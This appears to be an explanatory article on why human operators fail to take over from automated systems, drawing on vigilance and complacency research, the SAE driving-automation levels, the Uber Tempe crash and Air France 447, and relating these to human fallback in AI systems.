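# Operator error in accidents under unexpected conditions, and what it means for human fallback in AI systems

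## Operators, takeovers and operator error

An operator is a person who runs or watches a technical system and has to act when it goes wrong. Pilots, control-room staff in power stations and drivers of partly automated cars are all operators. In most of these jobs, a computer now does the routine work and the operator is there largely to step in when it can't. The fallback is whatever takes over at that point. It can be another machine, but it is very often the operator. A takeover is the transfer of control from the machine to a person, and it lasts from the first sign of trouble until the system is stable again.

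Several famous accidents involved a failed takeover. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, and aboard Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009, crews had to work out from misleading indications what their machine was doing, and did not do so in time. The usual verdict on such accidents is operator error, meaning an action or omission by the operator that an investigation names as a cause. Meshkati (1991) observes in *Human Factors in Large-Scale Technological Systems' Accidents* that people attributed Three Mile Island, Bhopal and Chernobyl primarily to operator error. He and many other researchers dispute how much the label explains.

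### From controlling to watching

A helmsman steering by hand sees the bow drift, turns the wheel and sees the bow come back. Every few seconds he learns how the ship is behaving and gets a little more practice in handling it. Automation takes the operator out of that loop. Meshkati describes the remaining job as supervisory control, in which one or more computers perform the frequent, routine control actions and the operator oversees the computers. The role is mostly passive, but it becomes active when something unexpected happens, an alarm sounds or equipment fails.

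The division of labour leaves operators with the emergencies that designers didn't foresee, a point Meshkati takes from the psychologist James Reason. Designers can't provide an automatic safety device for every way in which a large system might fail, because they can't foresee them all. They could often automate the response to the failures they did foresee, so operators face the remaining "non-design" emergencies after long stretches of having little to do. Lisanne Bainbridge made this one of her "Ironies of Automation" in 1983.

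Some takeovers are routine. A car whose automation works only in motorway traffic jams returns control whenever the jam clears, and its driver may take over twice a day without trouble. The hard takeovers are those that neither the designer nor the operator expected.

### What it means to name a person as the fallback

J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Levels 0 to 2, a person drives or supervises the whole time. At Level 3, the system does all the driving in the conditions it was designed for, and the person may attend to other things but must take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to bring the car to a stable stop (a "minimal risk condition") by itself.

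The person in a Level 3 car is a "fallback-ready user". FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, uses the J3016 definition of this user as someone who is qualified and able to operate the vehicle, and who is receptive to the system's requests to intervene and to evident failures that require a takeover without a request. That person becomes the driver on taking over. In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the April 2021 edition of J3016, the system continues driving for "at least several seconds" after its request.

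Two points in that document also matter outside driving. First, SAE International treats driving and performing the fallback as distinct functions, and notes that a system capable of one is not necessarily capable of the other. The note is about machines, but it seems just as true of people, because years of competent driving do not give someone practice in taking over a moving car halfway through a problem. Second, the standard uses "role" to mean what the design expects of a person, whatever that person actually does. A driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

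Naming a person as the fallback assigns a duty but does not by itself make the person able to carry it out. The standard provides for users who do not respond by defining a "failure mitigation strategy", in which the vehicle stops in its own path if the user does not respond for a prolonged time. It also states that it imposes no requirements, so "several seconds" is part of its description of Level 3 and not evidence that several seconds are enough. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) quotes a contributor to the standard as saying that the levels have "no in-betweens", meaning that the person in the seat of a car with Level 3 automation or higher is either a fallback-ready user or a passenger. That division is sensible for a classification, but a person's readiness varies during a journey.

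### The five steps of a takeover

In an invented example, a controller at a small waterworks reads a chlorine sensor and adjusts a dosing pump to hold the chlorine at a set level. It is night, and one operator is watching the screens. Slime slowly coats the sensor, so it reads too low. The controller compensates by dosing more, which keeps the displayed value on target while the true level climbs. Eventually the pump reaches its maximum, the reading falls, an alarm sounds and the controller switches to manual mode. Forty minutes later, the storage tank will start sending out water with enough chlorine in it to make people ill.

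To prevent that, the operator has to get through five steps:

1. Notice that something is wrong. The alarm makes this easy, but the pump had been creeping upwards for an hour beforehand, and nothing else on the screen looked odd.
2. Withstand the surprise. After months of quiet nights the alarm is a jolt, and the operator has to keep from grabbing the nearest control.
3. Diagnose the problem. A low reading can mean too little chlorine or a bad sensor. A pump running flat out from a full chemical tank points to the sensor.
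4. Act, with whatever skill is left. The operator must stop the pump by hand, shut the outlet and test a sample of the water, which nobody on the shift has done for a year.
5. Stabilise the system in time, with the true chlorine level back within limits before the forty minutes are up.

The next five sections follow this order. Real takeovers don't always do so, since people often act in order to diagnose (stopping a pump to see how the reading changes) and go back when a diagnosis turns out wrong. Still, the sequence shows why a takeover is harder than any one of its steps. If an operator had a 90 per cent chance of managing each step, given success at the steps before it, the chance of managing all five would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. These figures are made up, and a second attempt at a step would raise the overall chance. But second attempts take time, and more time spent on diagnosis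 leaves less for action.

Researchers use three further terms to describe what the operator needs. Situation awareness is knowing what the system is doing, what that means and what the system will do next. At the waterworks, the operator would need to know that the pump is at its maximum, that the controller has been compensating for something, and that the tank will soon send out bad water. An operator can know that the pump is at its maximum without knowing the other two facts.

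A mental model is an operator's internal picture of how the system works, which the operator uses to explain what is on the screen and predict what comes next. Operators can explain the night's events only if their mental model includes the fact that the controller acts on the chlorine reading, which may differ from the actual chlorine level.

Workload is how much of a person's limited attention and working memory (the few items they can hold in mind at once) a task takes up. It depends on the equipment as well as the task. A National Academies panel, advising the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission after Three Mile Island, imagined a control-room crew facing a sudden burst of alarms. The panel noted that if the displays give only raw data, the crew must combine the values in their heads, which uses up memory they need for the emergency. It said that fatigue, shift patterns and how managers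 treat their staff also affect whether such a crew copes.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Operators can make different kinds of error in a takeover, and the remedies differ. James Reason's *Human Error* (1990) gives the standard classification, which is based on what the person intended. In a slip, the operator has a sound plan but does something else by accident, such as pressing the button for pump B when they meant to stop pump A. In a lapse, the operator forgets part of a sound plan. They might close the outlet valve, answer the telephone and then forget to test the sample. In a mistake, the operator does what they intended, but the plan is wrong. For example, they wrongly decide that the pump must be failing, start the spare one and dose the water even more heavily.

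People often notice slips quickly because the result differs from what they were trying to do. Mistakes lack this signal because the person carries out the action as planned, even though the plan is wrong. An operator who sees a reading stay low after trying to raise it may conclude that the correction needs to be stronger.

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen sorted behaviour by how much thought it takes. Skill-based behaviour runs almost automatically, like keeping a car in its lane. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored or written rule, such as checking the supply and starting the spare pump when chlorine is low. In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule fits, so the person has to reason from a mental model. They think of possible causes, work out what each would look like on the instruments, and predict what an action would do before trying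 it. Reason combined the two schemes, placing slips and lapses at the skill-based level and dividing mistakes into misapplied rules and faulty reasoning.

An unforeseen event pushes operators towards knowledge-based reasoning almost by definition, because no rule from experience or written procedures covers it. This reasoning is slow because people can consciously work through only one thing at a time. It is also fragile, because it relies heavily on working memory just when alarms are competing for it, and because it can be no better than the operator's mental model, which a mostly passive job has done little to test. Operators get one attempt at reasoning about a new failure, without the thousands of repetitions with feedback that improve skilled action.

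Operators seldom go straight to reasoning. They first try the nearest rule, which is sensible because that rule is usually right. This is dangerous when an event resembles a familiar fault closely enough to trigger its rule, as the dirty sensor does. The National Academies panel drew a related distinction, borrowed from Lanir, between situational and fundamental surprise. After a situational surprise, people can find the right response using what they already know. A fundamental surprise shows that their beliefs about the world were wrong, so what they know may neither explain the event nor suggest a remedy. The panel had whole nations and industries in mind (its examples include Pearl Harbor and Sputnik), but the distinction fits a lone operator well enough. It also suggests that telling early which kind of surprise has occurred is a hard part of diagnosis.

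### Fitts and Jones, 1947

The systematic study of operator error began with military aircraft. Fitts (1949) recalls in *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design* that engineers had traditionally designed the machines, while psychologists took the designs as given and selected and trained people to use them. This changed during the Second World War. Walsh (2022) describes in *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* how American bombers, especially the B-17, kept crashing on landing even though the pilots were well trained and nothing was wrong with the aircraft. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the levers for the flaps and the landing gear were side by side and nearly indistinguishable. Pilots who meant to move the flaps were retracting the landing gear instead. Pilots of the C-47 transport, whose two controls were far apart and worked differently, did not make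 this mistake. Chapanis attached a small rubber-tyred wheel to the gear lever and a wedge to the flap lever, and by Walsh's account the confusion almost ended. She gives no crash counts, but a difference between the levers explains the contrast with the C-47 more easily than a difference between the pilots.

In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, at the US Army Air Forces' Aero Medical Laboratory in Ohio, looked for the same pattern on a larger scale, using interviews and written accounts to analyse 460 errors that pilots had made in operating cockpit controls. They started from the proposition, which Walsh quotes, that many accidents result directly "from the manner in which equipment is designed" and from where it sits in the cockpit. A newspaper story from the years after the war, *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, reports proportions from an air force study that is very probably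 this one, though the story names no authors. Half of the errors were substitutions, in which the pilot operated the wrong control. Confusion of flaps and wheels alone made up one in eight of all errors. Nearly a fifth were adjustment errors, in which the pilot moved a control too far, too little or too slowly, and in nearly another fifth the pilot forgot to do something. In the rest, pilots moved a control the wrong way, moved it unintentionally or could not reach it.

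Fitts and Jones covered instrument-reading errors separately in the Aero Medical Laboratory's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947). They collected 270 anonymous, first-hand accounts in which pilots described in detail an error they had made or watched someone else make. The largest class, at 18 per cent, involved instruments with several pointers or a rotating dial. Most of these were altimeters misread by 1,000 feet, which made up 13 per cent of all the errors. In another 17 per cent, the pilot read an indication backwards, so the correction made things worse. In 9 per cent, the pilot trusted an instrument that was not working, much as the waterworks operator might trust the sensor. The errors were not confined to novices or to any one group of pilots. Fitts and Jones concluded that better design should be able to eliminate most of them, but that much more research was needed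 to establish what better design was.

These percentages are shares of the errors that pilots remembered and chose to report, so they don't measure how often pilots erred per flight or how many errors ended in a crash. Fitts described the method as a way of finding and defining problems, not a substitute for controlled experiments. When *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) applied the categories to people driving cars and using computers, the classes for control errors carried over better than those for errors in reading instruments.

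Fitts also gave a statistical reason for studying the human part of a system. When a person and a machine contribute independent errors, the squares of those errors add up. If the machine's typical error is 10 and the person's is 50, the total is the square root of 10² + 50², or about 51, so a perfect machine would reduce the total by only 2 per cent. The formula describes continuous errors, such as those in aiming or navigation, so it can't be used to calculate the odds of a failed takeover. It also assumes that the errors are independent, but in a takeover they are linked, because the machine's failure is what puts the person in difficulty. If the two errors in this example rose and fell together perfectly, the total would be 60.

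Most of the control errors in the 1947 study look like slips and lapses in Reason's sense, made by pilots who were already flying the aircraft and knew what they wanted to do. A wheel-shaped knob helps such pilots find the right control, but it would not help the waterworks operator, who has already found the right button for the spare pump and is wrong about why the reading is low.

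## Noticing that something is wrong

At the waterworks, the dosing pump's rate rose slowly for an hour before the alarm sounded. The operator was there to watch the screen that showed the rise, but missed it. People often miss changes like this. Since the 1940s, psychologists have measured how well people watch for rare events, and their results suggest that people are poor at monitoring reliable machines.

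### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators missed targets late in their watches. He built a plain dial whose pointer moved one step each second and occasionally jumped two. Observers had to respond to each double jump. Gizmodo gives the rate as about 12 double jumps per half-hour, or about one in every 150 movements, in watches that usually lasted two hours. The jumps weren't hard to see, but detections fell by about 10 per cent after half an hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the watch.

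When people must watch for rare events, their performance declines over time, which researchers call the vigilance decrement. They have found it in a wide range of tasks. At least half of the decline usually occurs in the first 15 minutes. People can also become slower to respond. In one study, 52 volunteers watched a simulated air traffic display for two hours and took longer and longer to respond to changes. Mackworth found that shorter sessions, breaks and feedback all helped, and that amphetamines helped for a while.

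A watcher's detection rate can fall because the watcher has become worse at telling a double jump from a single one, or because the watcher wants to be surer before responding. Signal detection theory separates the two by counting false alarms as well as detections. It defines sensitivity as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of signals that the watcher reports, F is the share of non-signals wrongly reported as signals, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. If H falls from 84 to 69 per cent while F falls from 2.3 to 0.6 per cent, d′ is 1 − (−2) = 3 at the start and 0.5 − (−2.5) = 3 at the end. This watcher misses about twice as many signals as before but can still distinguish them just as well, and has only become more reluctant to report them. That is a reasonable adjustment for someone who has learned that signals are rare. Experimenters find this greater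 reluctance in some tasks and a loss of sensitivity in others.

### Complacency and automation bias

Mackworth's watchers had no automated help. Operators who do can also miss the automation's failures through complacency or automation bias. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants because it has worked well so far. Automation bias means accepting a machine's output or advice instead of checking for oneself.

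At the waterworks, an operator who watches the pump's trend line for so long that they stop noticing changes shows the vigilance decrement. An operator who catches up on paperwork because the controller has worked well for months may be complacent. An operator who reads "chlorine low" and believes it without testing the water shows automation bias, as might someone who approves an AI agent's actions one after another. A break would help the first operator but would not lead the third to test the water.

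In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) produced complacency in the laboratory. Twenty-four adults worked on a simplified flight simulation. They kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, a gauge drifted away from its centre. The computer usually caught the fault, lit a red warning light and corrected the gauge within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to spot the drifting pointer and press the right key.

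The experimenters varied how often the computer missed faults. For some participants it caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block (87.5 per cent), for others it caught 9 of the 16 (56.25 per cent), and for the rest it alternated between these two rates from block to block. The experimenters told all participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also that the computer was not completely reliable and that participants were responsible for catching the faults it missed.

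The two groups detected faults equally well when they practised without the computer. Once they were using it, their detection rates did not differ significantly in the first block but did in all eleven later ones. After the fourth block, people whose computer alternated in reliability were catching more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed, while those whose computer had constant reliability still caught few. The experimenters switched the computer off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up.

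It made no significant difference whether the constant computer caught 87.5 or 56.25 per cent of the faults. This fits poorly with the idea that people trust a machine in proportion to its record, since at the lower rate the computer missed seven faults every ten minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues had expected consistency to matter because they thought people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it, and have no reason to revise that view if the device always behaves the same way. But with 24 people spread over four patterns of reliability, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the two constant rates.

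In a journal article the following year, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported that the gap became substantial after about 20 minutes. They also found that it disappeared when monitoring was the only task. People then detected the failures very efficiently, whether the computer's reliability was constant or variable. So the drifting pointers were visible enough, and the participants probably missed them because they were busy with the joystick and the fuel. An operator with nothing else to do may still miss failures, though, since Mackworth's watchers also had a single task and their performance still got worse.

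Poor checking is easy to overlook while the computer is working. If the computer catches a share r of the faults and the person catches a share h of those it misses, together they catch r + (1 − r)h. With r at 87.5 per cent, a person who catches 80 per cent of the missed faults brings the total to 97.5 per cent. A person who catches only 30 per cent (an invented figure) still brings it to about 91 per cent. If the computer fails completely, the totals fall to 80 and 30 per cent.

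These faults occurred about every 38 seconds, far more often than in any real cockpit or control room. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could also do harm when automation is at least 99 per cent reliable, but they did not test this. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research done since. They concluded that complacency arises mainly when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects both experts and novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affected both groups, whether they worked alone or in teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

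### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which draws on the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

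| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "other" and vehicle | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
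| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; recognises an emergency and holds back braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer, at 39 mph |

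The system detected Herzberg in good time but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, which would have shown her moving across the road. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber chose the one-second delay in braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During the delay, the system checked the hazard without alerting the operator. It would then brake hard only if its permitted braking could avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise, Uber relied on the operator to make the collision less severe.

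The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no interaction near the time of the crash. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the console, where she had put the phone. One of those looks lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash. Yet she took control within three seconds of an alert earlier in the trip that the system was disengaging, whereas the alert in the crash came too late to be of any use.

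The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. A rough calculation supports this. At 44 mph, the car needed about 70 feet to stop at the braking rate police estimated for that road. A reaction time of 1.5 seconds adds just under 100 feet, so a driver who noticed Herzberg at least 2.6 seconds before impact could have stopped short of her. Police later drove the same car there at night and saw an officer in similar dark clothing from 637 feet away, but they were travelling at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

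Uber had also removed another safeguard. Until the autumn of 2017, it put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to log events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a simpler tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, put two people in each car.

The other safeguard was the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber's design deactivated whenever its system was driving. Both companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars shared frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system on. Automatic braking alone avoided hitting her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed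 ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, so the exact figures deserve some caution. By December 2018, Uber and Volvo had resolved the incompatibility by changing the radar frequencies and setting rules for which system's braking took priority.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Prosecutors later charged the operator. Uber rarely checked its in-car video, but in the eleven months to February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule.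 NTSB investigators found no evidence that Uber had ever reviewed her video.

### Is "complacency" only hindsight?

The NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that the term "complacency" redescribes a failure to check without explaining it. Investigators know that a person missed something, infer that they checked too little, and give complacency as the reason. If nothing had gone wrong, the same amount of checking might have seemed a sensible use of time.

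It might even have been sensible, because checking takes effort. Suppose each check causes a loss of c, faults arise at a rate of λ per hour, and each hour that a fault goes unseen causes a loss of k. Checking every T hours then causes a loss of c/T per hour. A fault waits T/2 hours on average before the next check, so delay adds a loss of λkT/2 per hour. The total is lowest when T = √(2c/(λk)). If faults become 100 times rarer, the best interval between checks becomes ten times longer. Even an operator who always checks at the best interval will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the machine fails.

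Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, who made this objection in 2000, also suggested answering it by comparing how often people check with how often they should. Complacency can then be measured as a shortfall in checking, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey did this in 2008 with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. They worked out which readings a participant needed to verify a computer's diagnosis of a fault, and recorded which ones the participant looked up. People generally looked up too few. Those who had met wrong diagnoses during training checked more than those who had only received warnings about them, so this kind of training may help even if simple practice doesn't.

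The formula suits the waterworks, where harm builds up gradually, better than it suits a car. Herzberg was in view when the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and on the rough calculation above the operator had to notice her by 2.6 seconds. Only a look at the road during those three seconds could have helped, and the operator's last look down covered all of them. In the last three minutes of the trip the operator looked down 23 times, and 16 of those looks lasted less than three seconds. A habit of such short looks can continue for a long time without an accident, because each one leaves part of a three-second window in which the operator could still notice a hazard.

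By this standard she was checking too little, since her job required her to watch continuously. It is less clear that anyone could do that job for long, because attention in vigilance experiments fades within half an hour. Uber required a break only after four and a half hours of sustained driving.

### Do attention warnings help?

After the crash, Uber returned to two people per car and began monitoring the operator's attentiveness in real time. Many partly automated cars on sale have a simpler system that warns drivers who take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road for too long. A simulator study shows why such monitoring is needed. Volunteers who watched for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a partly automated car detected fewer as time passed and found the watching stressful.

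Warnings change how drivers behave, but not always as intended. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, published a study of 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. The drivers learned to answer the car's reminders quickly, so fewer reminders escalated. But they also looked away and did other things more often around the time of a reminder, as though they had learned how much inattention the system allowed.

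Warnings can also come too late. In Tempe, a warning set to sound after the operator had looked down for three seconds would have come three seconds before impact, leaving less than half a second to find Herzberg before it was too late to stop. The warning might still have reduced the speed of the collision.

Even a perfect eye tracker records only where the eyes are pointing. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The experimenters had added a matchbox-sized picture of a gorilla to the image, and 83 per cent of the radiologists failed to report it, although many of them had looked straight at it.

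## Surprise and stress in the first minute

The waterworks operator has forty minutes to act once the alarm sounds, which is plenty of time, but the first minute may still go badly. The alarm can trigger a startle reflex, and the operator also learns from it that the plant isn't doing what they thought.

### Startle and surprise

Startle is a brief reflex to a sudden, intense stimulus. The eyes blink within about a twentieth of a second, the neck and shoulders tighten, and the movement is usually over in a second or two. The effect on work lasts longer. In experiments for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Richard Thackray startled volunteers with loud noises while they worked. Their performance on simple tracking with a control stick mostly recovered within a few seconds, but research of this kind suggests that decisions can remain slower and less accurate for half a minute or more.

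People are surprised when what they perceive doesn't match what they expected. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, in *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*, describe surprise as lasting longer than startle but give it no fixed duration. That makes sense, because surprise can last until the person finds an explanation that fits. If they can't find one, they may feel that they are losing control, and their stress grows. A lightning strike on an aircraft can cause both startle and surprise. A fuel gauge that slowly rises in flight would surprise a pilot without startling them, and a starting pistol can startle a runner who is expecting it.

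Startled people sometimes act without knowing it. *Startle Effect* (Jackman, 2012) describes an Airbus A340 that was flying from Caracas to Paris when a gust briefly pushed it over its speed limit and set off an alarm. The pilot who was supposed to be monitoring disconnected the autopilot and pulled his sidestick back for six seconds, as far as three-quarters of its travel. He later said he didn't remember doing this. French investigators thought the pull was probably a reflex. Psychologists have documented the startle reflex thoroughly, but investigators have to infer its role in any particular accident because flight recorders capture only the movements of the controls.

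### What stress does to attention and memory

In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook reviewed earlier experiments and proposed that emotional arousal reduces the number of cues a person uses, an effect called attentional narrowing. People drop the cues that seem least important first, so mild narrowing can help by removing distractions, but further narrowing removes information they need. A waterworks operator who stares at the chlorine reading might first stop noticing a radio in the corner, and then the pump rate that would explain the reading.

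In 1971 Gershon Weltman and colleagues tested attentional narrowing on people who believed they were in some danger. They told volunteers in a pressure chamber that it was simulating a dive to 60 feet, although the pressure never changed. The volunteers became anxious and their heart rates rose. They did as well as a comparison group on the task in front of them but missed many more of the lights at the edge of their vision. Experiments like this one support attentional narrowing fairly well, but it is harder to use for prediction because a cue's importance depends on what the person believes is happening, so someone who thinks the pump has failed will watch the pump.

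The evidence that stress impairs working memory is more mixed than accounts of accidents suggest. Grant Shields and colleagues combined dozens of experiments in 2016 and found an impairment, but it was small on average. Many such experiments test people ten minutes or more after the stress begins, when the hormone cortisol is high, so their results may not apply to the first minute of an emergency, when cortisol has hardly risen. An operator may well lose track of things in that minute, but competing alarms could cause this even in someone calm.

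People under stress also tend to persist with their first plan, as they do to some extent when calm. In 1942 Abraham Luchins taught people a long formula for measuring out water with three jugs, and most of them kept using it on later problems that had a much shorter solution. Shields and colleagues found that stress made people somewhat worse at switching between ways of doing a task. In a 1987 experiment by Giora Keinan, people who expected electric shocks, which were never given, often chose an answer before they had looked at all the options. The evidence from real emergencies is weaker because it comes mostly from accidents. Investigators already know that the plan was wrong, and operators who persisted with a good plan rarely appear in accident reports.

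### The inverted U

Training manuals often show the effect of stress on performance as an upside-down U, with performance improving as stress rises from low to moderate and getting worse as stress becomes high. The curve goes back to Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, who in 1908 trained mice to choose a white passage over a black one by giving them electric shocks for wrong choices. Stronger shocks made the mice learn faster when the passages were easy to tell apart, but the mice learned fastest with medium shocks when the difference was harder to see.

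Yerkes and Dodson used only a few mice in each condition and measured how many trials the mice needed to learn a habit. Later writers replaced shock strength with "arousal" or "stress", and learning with performance in general.

The resulting curve of performance against stress is a weak guide to emergencies because there is no agreed scale of stress and the peak moves with the task. If operators tested at two levels of stress do better at the higher one, both levels can be placed to the left of the peak. If they do worse, both can be placed to the right, and if they do the same, the levels can be placed on opposite sides. The curve fits every result, so it predicts nothing unless we know beforehand where the peak is.

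Plotting performance as a single line also hides how stress can affect two parts of a job differently. Weltman's volunteers did the main task normally while missing the lights. A pilot could likewise keep the wings roughly level while losing track of height and speed.

### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people aboard, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009. French investigators recovered its recorders from the Atlantic seabed two years later. This account comes from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation authority.

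An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the air stops flowing smoothly over the wings and they lose much of their lift. This is a stall, and the pilot recovers from it by lowering the nose. The A330's computers normally prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the sidestick all the way back. If they lose reliable speed readings, they switch to a mode called alternate law, which removes this protection and leaves only a warning. In level flight at cruising height, the angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the value that sets off the warning.

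The captain had left to rest about eight minutes before the trouble began. The aircraft was crossing a belt of tropical storms in the dark. The younger of the two co-pilots, aged 32, was flying from the right seat. He had been uneasy about the storms and had talked repeatedly about climbing above the cloud. His colleague in the left seat had more than twice his flying hours.

Ice crystals then blocked the probes that measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 Universal Time the autopilot disconnected with a loud alarm, and the younger pilot said he had the controls. The aircraft had begun to roll to the right, reaching about 8 degrees in two seconds. The younger pilot moved his sidestick from side to side, more or less from stop to stop, and also pulled it back. Within about ten seconds he had raised the nose to 11 degrees, compared with about 2.5 degrees in the cruise. The aircraft soon climbed at up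 to 7,000 feet a minute. Two stall warnings sounded, each for less than a second. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the other pilot said they had lost the speeds and began to read out failure messages.

He then noticed the climb and told the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. After 31 seconds the left-hand display showed a correct speed again, 223 knots, which was about 50 knots less than before the trouble began. After 44 seconds the roll was under control and the nose was about 6 degrees up.

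Two seconds later the stall warning started again and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying set full thrust and raised the nose. The aircraft began to shake, climbed to about 38,000 feet and started to fall. Within a minute of the autopilot disconnecting, the aircraft had left its flight envelope, the range of speeds and heights at which it can fly.

The captain returned at 2:11:42. By then the aircraft was at about 35,000 feet and falling at some 10,000 feet a minute, with an angle of attack over 40 degrees. None of the three pilots mentioned the continuous stall warning before the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

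The climb used up speed quickly. The aircraft was moving through the air at roughly 240 metres a second. Coasting 900 metres upwards would slow it to √(240² − 2 × 9.8 × 900), or about 200 metres a second, a loss of one sixth before counting the extra drag. The engines were also producing less thrust than level flight required, because the automatic system had been slowing the aircraft slightly for turbulence when it disconnected.

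Yet the loss of the speed readings did not itself put the aircraft in danger. In BEA's simulation of the first 50 seconds without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft gradually rolled, but its altitude and nose angle changed little. A pilot who had made small corrections to the roll and otherwise left the sidestick alone would have had time to think.

### What the cues suggested

It is easier to understand how three trained pilots missed a stall if we consider each cue with what the crew knew at that moment, rather than with hindsight. The last column below, based largely on BEA's analysis, gives only possible interpretations because the pilots said little about what they thought was happening.

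| Cue | What caused it | What it might have suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot disconnects | The speed readings disagreed | Something has failed, so fly by hand |
| Displayed height drops by about 300 feet | The iced probes also distorted the height reading | The aircraft has sunk, so raise the nose |
| Two very brief stall warnings | The nose-up inputs increased the angle of attack | A false alarm, since the computers prevent stalls |
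| A message gives a maximum speed but no minimum | The computers had switched to alternate law | The danger is flying too fast |
| An arrow shows the aircraft accelerating | A speed reading jumped as its probe thawed | The aircraft is gaining speed |
| Guidance bars on the display call for a climb | The guidance system came back on with a climb as its target | Following the bars will keep the aircraft level |
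| Shaking and loud air noise | The stall | The aircraft is flying too fast |
| The stall warning stops | The measured speeds fell below 60 knots | The last action worked |
| The stall warning returns when the nose goes down | A speed reading rose above 60 knots again | Lowering the nose brings on a stall |

The last two cues came from a safeguard against false alarms. The angle-of-attack sensors need reasonable airflow, so the designers made the system ignore them when all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. This aircraft was descending so steeply in its stall that its measured speeds fell that low. Lowering the nose, the correct action, brought the readings back and set off the stall warning, and raising it could stop the warning again. At least twice, the pilot flying appears to have responded to the returning warning by pulling back.

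The pilots also got no message that their speed readings were unreliable. The computers had detected that the readings disagreed and had rejected them, but the screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust control. The other pilot then tried to help by switching his colleague's display to another source of speed, but the original source was about to recover, so the switch left his colleague with a wrong reading for longer.

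There is some direct evidence that the pilot flying thought the aircraft was going too fast. Fifty-one seconds after the continuous warning began, he said he had the impression that they had speed. He reduced the engines to idle and then tried to extend the speedbrakes. Both actions would make sense in an aircraft flying too fast but are wrong in one stalling for lack of speed.

### How much of it was startle?

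BEA attributes the first, excessive pull on the sidestick to startle and emotional shock, made worse by a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude. The timing of the pull is consistent with this explanation. In another case of lost speed readings that BEA examined, both pilots pulled back when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go, but the aircraft's altitude never changed by more than 600 feet.

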